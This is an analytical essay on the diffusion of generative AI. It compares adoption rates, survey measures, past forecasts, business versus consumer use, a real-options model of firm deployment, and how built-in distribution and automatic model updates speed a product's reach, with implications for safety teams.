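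The start dates are debatable, and the economists chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. If the count starts in 1977, when three popular home computers were already on sale, the PC took seven years to reach 20%, and generative AI's lead grows. If the count for generative AI starts in 2020 with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, it took about four years to reach 40%, only about a year less than the internet. Generative AI spread faster than the PC under any reasonable choice of dates, but its lead over the internet depends heavily on the start dates.

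Deming gave another reason for the speed in an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*. Generative AI runs on computers and networks that people already had, which he described as base layers for the new technology. That makes the comparison a poor guide to how much people value AI, because trying a free product in a browser is much easier than buying a computer. This matters much less for a safety team, because a fault reaches users whether they came because the product was valuable or because it was free, and the next AI product will launch onto the same networks.

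Generative AI may also be ahead of the internet mainly because more people used it early on, rather than because its use has grown faster since. Between the internet's second and seventh years, the share of Americans using it rose from 20% to 60%, an average of 8 points a year. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reports that generative AI gained 10 points in the year to August 2025, which is only slightly faster, although a single year is thin evidence. Among older people, however, AI seems to have spread faster than the internet did. In Epoch AI's polling from late 2025, about 34% of registered voters aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week. The internet reached a similar share of that age group around 2007, twelve years after it opened to commercial traffic.

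### First use and deep use

Narayanan, who separates the invention of AI methods from their later adoption, thought the survey showed the opposite of what its title claimed (Goldman, 2024, *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*). He called the paper a "hype case study" because its 40% figure would count someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. The paper's first version estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which Narayanan called a "glacial pace". He also doubted that people who had spent thousands of dollars on an early PC used it only once a month.

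He and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A company can make a product available to everyone in a day, they write, but people need time to change their habits and learn what the product is good for and how to avoid its risks. Organisations need longer still. Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity, because factory owners gained little by putting them into existing buildings. The gains came after owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

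They expect it to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Some hospitals tried a more complex tool, made by the medical software company Epic, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

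The record so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy as a whole. Even Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who thinks most people have underestimated it, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC is harder to judge, because the government's 1984 questions about computer use were yes-or-no and provide no hours of use to compare with those for AI.

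Several findings suggest that deep use is growing faster than they imply. In later versions of the survey paper, the estimate of assisted work hours rose first to 1–5% and then to 1–7%. The amount of text that OpenAI's systems processed grew 50-fold between November 2023 and October 2024, while ChatGPT's users roughly tripled. Epoch AI infers from this that use per person may have grown by up to 20 times. This estimate is rough, because longer answers would raise it even if nobody relied on the product more. Epoch also cites Pew surveys in which people reported using chatbots about as often in 2024 as in 2022.

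Workers don't always wait for their employers to reorganise. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot. The slow institutional change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe limits what companies can gain from AI, but it does much less to limit how many employees paste work documents, such as contracts, into chatbots on their own phones.

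In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give another counterexample. They note that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, almost a year after their release. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI gave ChatGPT an automatic switch that chose the model for the user. Choosing a model had been the obstacle for most people, and the switch removed it without requiring them to learn anything new.

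Slow diffusion leaves time to notice harms that come from dependence on a technology, but not harms that can happen the first time someone uses it. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to let its doctors use an AI system, while its patients can already ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

### How past forecasts turned out

Reference classes are one way to make a forecast, and the results of past forecasts show how large the errors tend to be. Few people made numerical predictions about AI use that anyone can now check. The market research firm EMARKETER made two in 2023. *Generative AI adoption climbed faster than smartphones, tablets* predicted 77.8 million users within two years of ChatGPT's launch, and *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow* predicted that 34% of the US population would be users by 2025. The first prediction is almost certainly also for the United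 States alone, because ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users worldwide by November 2023.

Expert panels began later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make monthly forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit. Narayanan is one of the paper's many authors. Among other things, the experts forecast what share of US work hours generative AI will assist, as estimated by future rounds of the survey by Bick and his colleagues or by a similar study. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces their answers from before November 2025.

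Todd, who joined the same panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also covers superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER: US users, late 2024 | 77.8 million | 82 to 92 million aged 18 to 64 alone |
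| EMARKETER: share of US population, 2025 | 34% | probably at least 38% |
| Expert panel: share of US work hours, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| OpenAI: a billion weekly ChatGPT users | end of 2025 | August 2026 |

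The first two outcomes are estimates. About 205 million Americans are aged 18 to 64, so the survey's 40% and its corrected 45% give 82 and 92 million users in late 2024. EMARKETER's forecast was too low even without counting people under 18 or over 64, unless it defined a user more strictly. On the corrected figures, about 37% of the age group, or 76 million people, had used generative AI in the previous week. If EMARKETER meant weekly use, its forecast was very accurate for that group.

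For 2025, the survey's 54.6% comes to about 112 million people aged 18 to 64. If a third of older Americans also used AI, as in Epoch's poll, the total passes 130 million, or 38% of the population, not counting teenagers. EMARKETER's forecast was therefore probably too low again, but not by much. Its analysts could see how fast ChatGPT had spread at first, which the household trend leaves out. Over a short horizon, this helped them more than a century of data on other technologies would have.

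Todd's title is a fair summary of his evidence on what AI can do, which fills most of the article, but it fits the evidence on adoption less well. The experts' forecast of work hours was 4%, which is 1.7 percentage points below the actual figure of 5.7%, and the outcome was within the range that Todd himself had given. The error is larger as a proportion, since the actual figure was over 40% above the forecast. The corrected question order may explain part of the error, because it raised measured use by about an eighth. Raising the forecast by the same proportion would bring it only to 4.5%.

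The forecasters underestimated revenue by even more, and *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, was also much too low. But revenue can grow without new users, because one company that runs coding agents all day can pay as much as thousands of subscribers. The paying share of ChatGPT's users fell from about 5.5% to 4% between January 2024 and April 2025, according to counts that Epoch AI cites. Unexpectedly high revenue is therefore better evidence of heavy use by some customers than of wide use by the public.

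Some forecasts were too high. OpenAI was too optimistic about its own user numbers, which fits Todd's finding that AI company leaders tended to expect things slightly too soon. Todd's own revenue forecast may also have been too high. His median for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

The expert panel's later forecasts can't be checked yet. Its members expected AI to assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, while Todd expected 12% by 2027. The share was 5.7% in 2025, so it would have to grow about 18% a year to reach the panel's 2027 figure and about 45% a year to reach Todd's. The midpoint of the survey's range for late 2024 is 4%, so the share grew by roughly 40% in the following year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 11%.

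## Consumer and business adoption compared

Measures of AI adoption other than hours of work range from 16% to 62% for the United States in 2026. They differ because some count people and others count firms, and because they set different thresholds for what counts as use. The gaps also matter for safety because they suggest that employers don't know about much of the AI use in their own firms.

### The figures for 2026

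The broadest count of individuals is in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys. That count includes anyone who says they use generative AI, at work or elsewhere. Nearly 90% of these users report using it every week, but only about a quarter report using it every day. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos measured heavier use by asking people how many days in the past week they had used an AI service.

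Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers employees and counts as a user anyone who uses AI in their job at least a few times a year. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported the latest result in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American businesses, counts the customers that pay for AI, and TechInformed reported its figure for July. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies whether AI has had any effect on their operating profit. The share that said yes was flat in *The state of AI in 2026*.

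| Who | What counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Any use of generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Adults | Use on at least six days a week | 19%, up from 8% in March | July 2026 |
| Employees | Use at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |
| Employees | Daily use at work | 16% | August 2026 |
| Businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% | Late 2026 |
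| Ramp's customers | Paying for an AI product | 56% | July 2026 |
| Companies in McKinsey's survey | Any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | 2026 |

### Why the measures disagree

Polls of individuals disagree even when their questions look alike. SSRS's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) found that 52% of American adults used a chatbot every week in February 2026. In the same month, 51% of the adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said they didn't use chatbots at all. By May, SSRS's weekly figure had reached 65%, higher than Stanford's 62% for any use that month. Weekly users can't outnumber all users, so some of these polls must be wrong by at least a few points.

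Estimates of daily use vary even more. Pew Research Center found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily, three times the share that Epoch AI and Ipsos recorded a month later for use on at least six days. Pew asked people about their habits, while Epoch asked about one particular week, and someone who uses a chatbot "about once a day" may well not use it on weekends. The jump from 8% to 19% probably reflects a real increase, but its size is uncertain. The October poll, covered in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), can't extend the series because its highest answer option is "5 or more days". Estimates of daily use at work also differ. For November 2025, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives 23% for daily professional use, about double the 12% in the survey by Bick and his colleagues.

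Wording matters just as much in surveys of firms. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used it only for its accounts would have answered no. In November the Bureau changed this to "any of its business functions". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reported that the share answering yes went from 10% in September to 17.3% after the change. Anyone who treated the two numbers as one series would conclude that business use had grown 73% in two months. A Census economist opposed the change for this reason, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

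The wording changed again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order, and the question now asks about "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The form explains that this is a new name for AI, so the effect may be small, but the 25% figure probably includes answers to the new question.

Firm size matters because most American firms are tiny but most people work for large ones. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. In Willison's averages of the Census data, about 41% of these large firms were using AI by October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

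Allen compared three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In the survey by Bick and his colleagues, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because the surveys sampled different kinds of firms and counted different things.

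Differences in firm size can explain only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weights the Census answers by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counts a thousand times, but this raises the 18% only to 32%. No weighting could raise it to 78%, because even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% reported using AI the following spring, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most of the gap must therefore come from who answers the surveys and what they count as using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes the gap mostly to measurement.

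Executives seem to count even light use of AI as adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm. Allen suggests that executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

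McKinsey's adoption figure is higher still, at 88% of companies in November 2025. Baily, Byrne and colleagues explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that McKinsey used a convenience sample, which doesn't represent firms as a whole and included many large corporations. Even in this sample, most companies that use AI do not seem to have seen any effect on profit.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) shows 50.4% of businesses paying for AI in March 2026, compared with a Census Bureau estimate of 18.9% using it. Ramp counts payments instead of survey answers, which avoids the problem of what people think counts as AI but misses free tools and the AI features built into other software. Those omissions should make Ramp's figure the lower of the two. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Ramp's customers adopt new technology earlier than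 other firms, as Epoch AI suspected in 2025.

Whether a firm pays for AI is also a poor measure of how much it uses. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the median firm spent about $11 per employee a month, while the top 1% spent about $7,450. Lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less use, either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the top 1% cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August 2026, and that the price of a given amount of AI text had fallen 41% since March.

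### AI use that employers don't see

Some employees use AI without their employer's knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI. The Census figures suggest that it still does.

In November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, but firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI employed only 32% of workers. Even if everyone at those firms used it, another 3% of all workers must have used it at workplaces that hadn't reported using AI. If only half the workers at those firms used it, that share would be 19% of all workers, or more than half of those who used AI at work. Some of these workers were in government, which the Census survey of businesses doesn't cover, so the share at firms that reported no AI use is smaller.

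Polling also suggests that many employees use their own AI tools at work. In March 2026, about half of those who used AI for work relied entirely on personal or free access, and a third used a service their employer provided, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). Some of those using personal or free access may have had permission, but a firm can't easily monitor or update a tool an employee opens in a private account.

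### One year of growth, measured three ways

The choice of measure affects how fast adoption appears to grow, as well as how high it appears to be. Gallup asked employees the same question in August 2025 and August 2026. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the earlier figures.

| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Gain | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | 8 points | 18% |
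| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% | 9 points | 39% |
| Every day | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 60% |

Daily use made the smallest gain in percentage points but grew more than three times as fast as any use in relative terms. Part of this is arithmetic, because a small number can grow by 60% more easily than a large one. A logistic curve accounts for this and, assuming everyone could eventually become a user, gives a growth rate r of 0.32 a year for any use and 0.54 for daily use. Daily use was therefore still spreading faster, though because of rounding, its 60% growth could be anything from 48% to 74%.

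The number of employees at risk from problems that can hurt someone the first time they use a product grew by about 18% over the year, while the number at risk from problems that develop with daily use, such as the gradual loss of a skill, grew by about 60%. A safety team that tracked only the number of users would have underestimated the growth in risk from daily use.

### From pilot to redesigned work

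A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, but a firm usually goes through several stages first. Suppose an insurer wants an AI system to help its staff answer questions about claims.

1. **Pilot.** A dozen employees try the system on old claims for a few weeks, and their managers check the answers.
2. **Security and legal review.** Security staff find out where customers' data would go and who could read it. Lawyers examine the contract, privacy law and who would pay for a wrong answer.
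3. **Integration.** Engineers connect the system to the claims database, restrict what each employee can see through it, and keep a record of its answers. The staff learn to use it.
4. **Redesign.** The insurer reorganises the work. Fewer people draft replies and more people check them, and eventually no one remembers the old procedure well enough to run it.

These stages delay and flatten the business adoption curve. While many firms are running pilots, few have finished integrating anything, so the count of full deployments rises slowly at first. Firms that start together finish at very different times, because a review may take a month at one and a year at another. Some firms give up along the way. The curve for redesigned work should therefore rise later and less steeply than the curve for pilots, and level off at a lower point.

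Gallup's figures fit this pattern. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for those tools. In May, 14% of employees at organisations with AI, or about 7% of all employees, strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Baily and colleagues list regulation, skill shortages and high costs among the obstacles.

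The smallest firms can skip most of the stages, since the owner of a three-person shop also handles its security and legal reviews. This may be why firms with one to four employees used AI more than firms with five to nineteen in Willison's averages. But the difference is only one or two percentage points, and the averages have no margins of error.

Because firms plan ahead, their adoption is easier to predict than consumers'. The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in the next six months, and Goldschlag found that they had anticipated an acceleration in early 2025. More recently, actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had expected. In the latest figures, 28.2% expect to be using AI. This should include businesses that already use it, though Lichtenberg describes it as "another 28.2%" on top of the current 25%, because the question is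 whether a business will be using AI, not whether it will start.

### When waiting makes sense

Firms can't recover the money they spend on integration and redesign, which gives them a reason to wait while the technology is improving quickly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) analyses this choice with a real-options model. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, and it has value because the investor can first see how things turn out. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, and the paper is purely theoretical.

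The model has two dates. AI has quality m₀ at the first date and M at the second. Nobody knows M in advance, but its average is μ. A firm with organisational skill k₀ earns Ak₀m₀ by using AI for the first period, where A measures how much the task matters to its business. Full deployment costs I, which the firm can't recover, and δ discounts money received at the second date. At the first date the firm chooses one of three actions, with these values:

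- Deploy: Ak₀m₀ − I + δA(k₀ + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]
- Wait: δE[max(Ak₀M − I, 0)]
- Pilot: −p + δE[max(A(k₀ + ℓ)M − I, 0)]

A firm that deploys earns money immediately and gains skill d from running the system. But its system captures only a share ρ of later improvements, because the firm built it around the older model. A firm that waits earns nothing at first. At the second date it sees M and pays for deployment only if that is profitable, which is why the formula takes the larger of the profit and zero. E is the average over all possible values of M. A pilot costs p and adds skill ℓ, and the firm can still decide later whether to deploy.

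Tewari illustrates the model with A = 1, k₀ = 0.8, I = 2, δ = 0.95, m₀ = 1, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12:

| Expected future quality, μ | Share of improvement captured, ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |

In the first two rows, faster expected progress turns immediate deployment from a loss into a small profit. It raises the value of waiting more, because a firm that waits gets the whole improvement when it buys, while a firm that has already deployed gets a fifth of it. It raises the value of a pilot most. Without a pilot, the firm will deploy at the second date only if 0.8M exceeds 2, which requires M to be above 2.5. With the extra skill from a pilot, the condition is that 1.2M exceeds 2, which requires M to be above only about 1.67.

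In the last row, the firm can easily swap in newer models, so deploying now is the best choice. With these numbers, a system has to capture about 48% of future improvement to justify deploying it now if μ is 1.8, and about 73% if μ is 2.4. More uncertainty about M, with the same average, also favours waiting and piloting, because the firm can then decline to deploy if progress disappoints, while the value of deploying now depends only on the average.

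The model also helps explain why consumers don't wait. A free chatbot that updates itself has an I of roughly zero and a ρ of roughly one, and at those values deploying is always better than waiting.

It is harder to say how many firms should wait, because the model's numbers are illustrative. Competition hurts firms that delay, but the model includes it only as a cost subtracted from the value of waiting or piloting. The model also stops at the second date. A real firm would face the same choice again a year later, and if AI were still improving quickly, it could have the same reason to keep waiting.

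Whether a firm should wait depends heavily on ρ. Programmers who pay for Anthropic's models switch to new ones quickly, which suggests that ρ is high when a model plugs into existing software. It is probably lower when a firm has reorganised jobs around what a particular model can do, so waiting makes more sense for redesigning work than for buying a chatbot subscription. The adoption model predicts many pilots and few full deployments, which matches the surveys, but so does the simpler explanation that many firms haven't found AI very useful. Tewari acknowledges that a firm with many pilots may be building skill or may just be failing to commit.

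### Epoch's 80% forecast so far

In 2025, when nearly 40% of businesses in Ramp's data were paying for AI, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the data and projected that about 80% would be paying by 2028. The actual figure for July 2026 was 56%, so the forecast is on course. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 40% in mid-2025 gives 58% for July 2026 if it reaches 80% at the start of 2028, and 53% if it reaches 80% at the end of that year.

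This agreement may be partly luck. In 2026 Ramp changed its method to capture more of firms' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have raised the later figures. Epoch had also reweighted the data to match the mix of American businesses. Growth has also been uneven. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth in November 2025, when the share was 45%. The share had passed 50% by March 2026, but by August Ramp described growth as slowing again. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives the September share only as "more than half".

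The forecast looks much too high for American businesses in general. The Census figure rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25% about a year later. A logistic curve through those two points, again with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 80% in early 2032. The Census Bureau also counts firms that use AI without paying for it, so the share that pays would probably reach that level later. Both dates are very uncertain because nobody knows the actual ceiling.

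### Fast to spread, hard to reverse

Consumers seem to adopt AI products quickly and to be able to stop using them easily, while businesses seem to adopt them more slowly and to find it harder to stop. The evidence on how fast each group adopts them is better than the evidence on how easily they can stop.

By May 2026, 62% of individuals used generative AI, while only about 20% of businesses used any AI. But this compares people with firms, most of which are very small. Among individuals, use at work is not far behind use outside work. In the survey by Bick and his colleagues, 50% of people used generative AI outside work in November 2025, and 41% of workers used it for their job. Use at work had also grown slightly faster over the previous year, by 31% compared with 26% for use outside work. Adoption by firms themselves spreads slowly, especially the redesign of work.

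The figures above show how many people and firms use AI, but not how many have stopped, so we can only infer from consumers' circumstances that they can drop it easily. Most pay nothing, have no contract and can choose among several similar products, and only a quarter of users turn to AI every day. The minority who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot are an important exception.

The best evidence suggests that AI has begun to replace other ways of getting work done in businesses. In a July 2026 poll, one in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*. If the contractor has since found other clients, switching off the AI leaves nobody to do the task.

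Other evidence suggests that most firms could still stop using AI. Ramp reports that the firms that spend the most on AI buy from several suppliers, so they could replace a faulty model with another. Executives surveyed for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab between May and July 2026 expected generative AI use to fall over the next three years in most of the seven countries covered, including the US. They would be unlikely to expect this if they thought their firms were locked in. And if AI has transformed work for only about 7% of employees, few firms have reached the stage at which stopping is hardest. Irreversible business use is therefore a risk for the coming years more than a problem in 2026. The Census Bureau and Ramp could test this by publishing how many firms stop using AI, since both track the same firms over time.

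A fault in a consumer chatbot leaves little time to respond, but users can usually manage without the product during a repair. A fault in a system that firms integrate carefully spreads more slowly, but a firm may be unable to switch the system off without stopping work. Employees who use personal accounts for their jobs face both problems. A faulty model reaches them as quickly as it reaches other consumers, their work may come to depend on it, and their employer cannot switch it off.

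## Distribution through existing apps, automatic model updates and price

A faulty model can reach people quickly because the company that makes it often controls its distribution. The company can put an assistant inside an app people already have, replace the model behind it overnight, or offer the assistant for free. Each of these shortens the slow start of the diffusion curve.

### Assistants inside existing apps

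Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, Instagram and Meta's other apps, is the clearest example of push distribution, in which a company gives a feature to its existing users without each of them choosing to adopt it. Meta says the assistant had a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch in September 2023. According to The News in Data, Google's Gemini took about 41 months to reach a billion and ChatGPT took about 44.

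ChatGPT's 44 months are for weekly users, a stricter count than monthly users. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, its 42nd month. By that measure, ChatGPT was about as fast as Gemini, and only Meta AI was clearly faster.

| Assistant | Company's own count | Sensor Tower's estimate for May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly users (May 2025) | not reported |
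| Gemini | 900 million monthly users (May 2026) | 662 million monthly users |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly users (September 2026) | 1.1 billion monthly users |
| Claude | none published | 245 million monthly users |

Even so, most of the people who had Meta AI in their apps apparently didn't use it. Meta's apps had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, 3% more than a year earlier, as Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported. That puts the installed base at about 3.5 billion in 2025, so a billion monthly users was less than a third of it. A simple product describes the situation:

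monthly users = installed base × share with the feature switched on × share of those who use it in a month.

The company can raise the middle term from zero to 100% in a day, but the last term depends on what people do and can grow slowly.

Gemini's early history shows that an installed base helps little if people have to seek out the product. Google launched it in March 2023 under the name Bard. In October 2024, 19 months later, it had 90 million monthly users, according to court documents cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). ChatGPT, from a company with no other popular product, had 100 million weekly users within a year. Gemini then grew to 350 million monthly users in five months, or 31% a month. New features helped later, and Google credited one of them, an image generator called Nano Banana, with bringing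 23 million new users to the app in September 2025.

Claude has grown almost as fast without being built into an app of comparable reach. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app went from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, which is about 27% a month. Push distribution is therefore one of several routes to fast growth, but it differs from the others because a fault can reach a very large number of people on the first day.

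### What counts as a user

When a company adds a feature that people didn't ask for, it is unclear who counts as a user. Suppose a company adds an AI button to the search bar of its messaging app, and 100 million people then open the app in a month. Of these, 60 million see a suggestion written by the AI, 25 million tap the button at least once (some of them while looking for a friend's name), 8 million type a question, and 2 million come back every week. The company could justify reporting several of these numbers as its monthly users.

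A safety team should choose the user count that fits the problem. If the AI's suggestions contain false medical advice, the team should count all 60 million people who saw a suggestion as exposed, including those who would tell a pollster that they never use AI. If the concern is emotional dependence, the team should focus on the 2 million who return each week.

Google Search raises this problem on a larger scale. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the links on a results page, and AI Mode lets people continue the search as a conversation. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reported in July 2026 that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described the two features as "one seamless search experience". This is convenient, but it also means that someone can start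 using a chatbot without deciding to.

Counts of Gemini app users are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that the sources disagree. Google's figure for May 2026 was 900 million, and Sensor Tower's was 662 million, about a quarter lower. 9to5Google understood an earlier Google figure to cover only the standalone app, so people who use Gemini inside other products may not explain the gap. Sensor Tower may also have missed some people, since it estimates use instead of counting it. But it applies the same method to every app, so its numbers are better than the companies' own for comparing Gemini with ChatGPT.

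There is good evidence that much of Gemini's use is deliberate. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that Gemini received 30% of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January, while ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, notes that Comscore gave no panel sizes or margins of error, but a change that large is unlikely to be noise. Google said that Gemini's daily users tripled in the year to July 2026. Monthly users did not triple even over the 16 months from March 2025, so people seem to be opening the app more often.

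### Agents that people have to set up

Personal agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email or buying things, are harder to distribute through existing apps because each person has to give the agent access to their accounts. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in August 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada, or about one in 40, had set up accounts, Veiga reported. That is fast for a new product, but slow for a company whose apps have billions of daily users. The figure counts sign-ups, so it may include people who tried Muse once and forgot about it.

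OpenAI offered its agents, called Dots, to its existing paying customers. It launched them in September 2026 for people on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December it opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers by then, as Faisal reported, though some of them may be on cheaper plans. The number of people who could use a Dot rose sharply that day, but the number who do will depend on how many connect their accounts. This setup step preserves some of the slow start that safety teams lose when a product is pushed to existing users. A company that already runs people's email and calendars could remove the step by giving its agent access to them by default.

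### New models arrive in a step

When a company replaces the model inside an assistant, users get the new model without having to do anything. If N people use the assistant and the company has moved a share s of them to the new model, the new model has sN users. The company controls s and can raise it gradually over several weeks or from zero to one in an afternoon. In the second case, the new model's diffusion curve is a step instead of an S-shaped curve.

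Google made a change of this kind in October 2026, when it stopped letting people without a paid plan choose their model in the Gemini app. Their menu now offers only "Auto", as Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels*. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* shows that these users now get only Flash-Lite, the lightest model in the range. Google doesn't publish how many of them there are. But in late 2025 it had about 300 million subscribers across all its services, including YouTube, and even if all of them had a Gemini plan, about 700 million of the app's billion monthly users would not. Many of these users may already have been using Flash-Lite. The rest changed models without downloading or agreeing to anything, and most of them got a weaker one.

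Google has updated its lightweight models almost every month, according to *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026). A safety team that takes six weeks to detect a fault would often find it only after a newer model had replaced the faulty one. The new model might not have the fault, but the team would have to check, and it would be working from complaints about a model that most people no longer used.

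Customers who choose their own models take a little longer to switch to new ones. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moves to the newest within two months, which is at the fast end. Google's customers there switched more slowly. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still the most used Gemini model after several versions of Gemini 2.5 had come out, although its share of Gemini use fell from 100% to under half within about a month.

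Epoch AI compares these times with phone updates. Half of eligible iPhones had moved from iOS 17 to iOS 18 after about five weeks, and 70% after about five months. If half of the remaining phones had updated every five weeks, 95% would have moved by then, so the later users updated much more slowly than the early ones. When an update needs users' consent, some keep the old version for a long time, but a chatbot runs on the company's computers, so old versions stay in use only if the company chooses to keep them.

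*State of AI* (2026) argues that customers switch models less readily than this, and that the first model to solve a customer's problem tends to keep that customer even after newer ones appear. The study analyzed 100 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) processed through OpenRouter, and grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. This is weak support for the study's conclusion, because neither model had a direct successor for most of those five months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. The study also counts anyone who returns to a model at all as retained, even a customer who has moved 95% of their work to a new one, whereas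 Epoch AI measured the amount of use.

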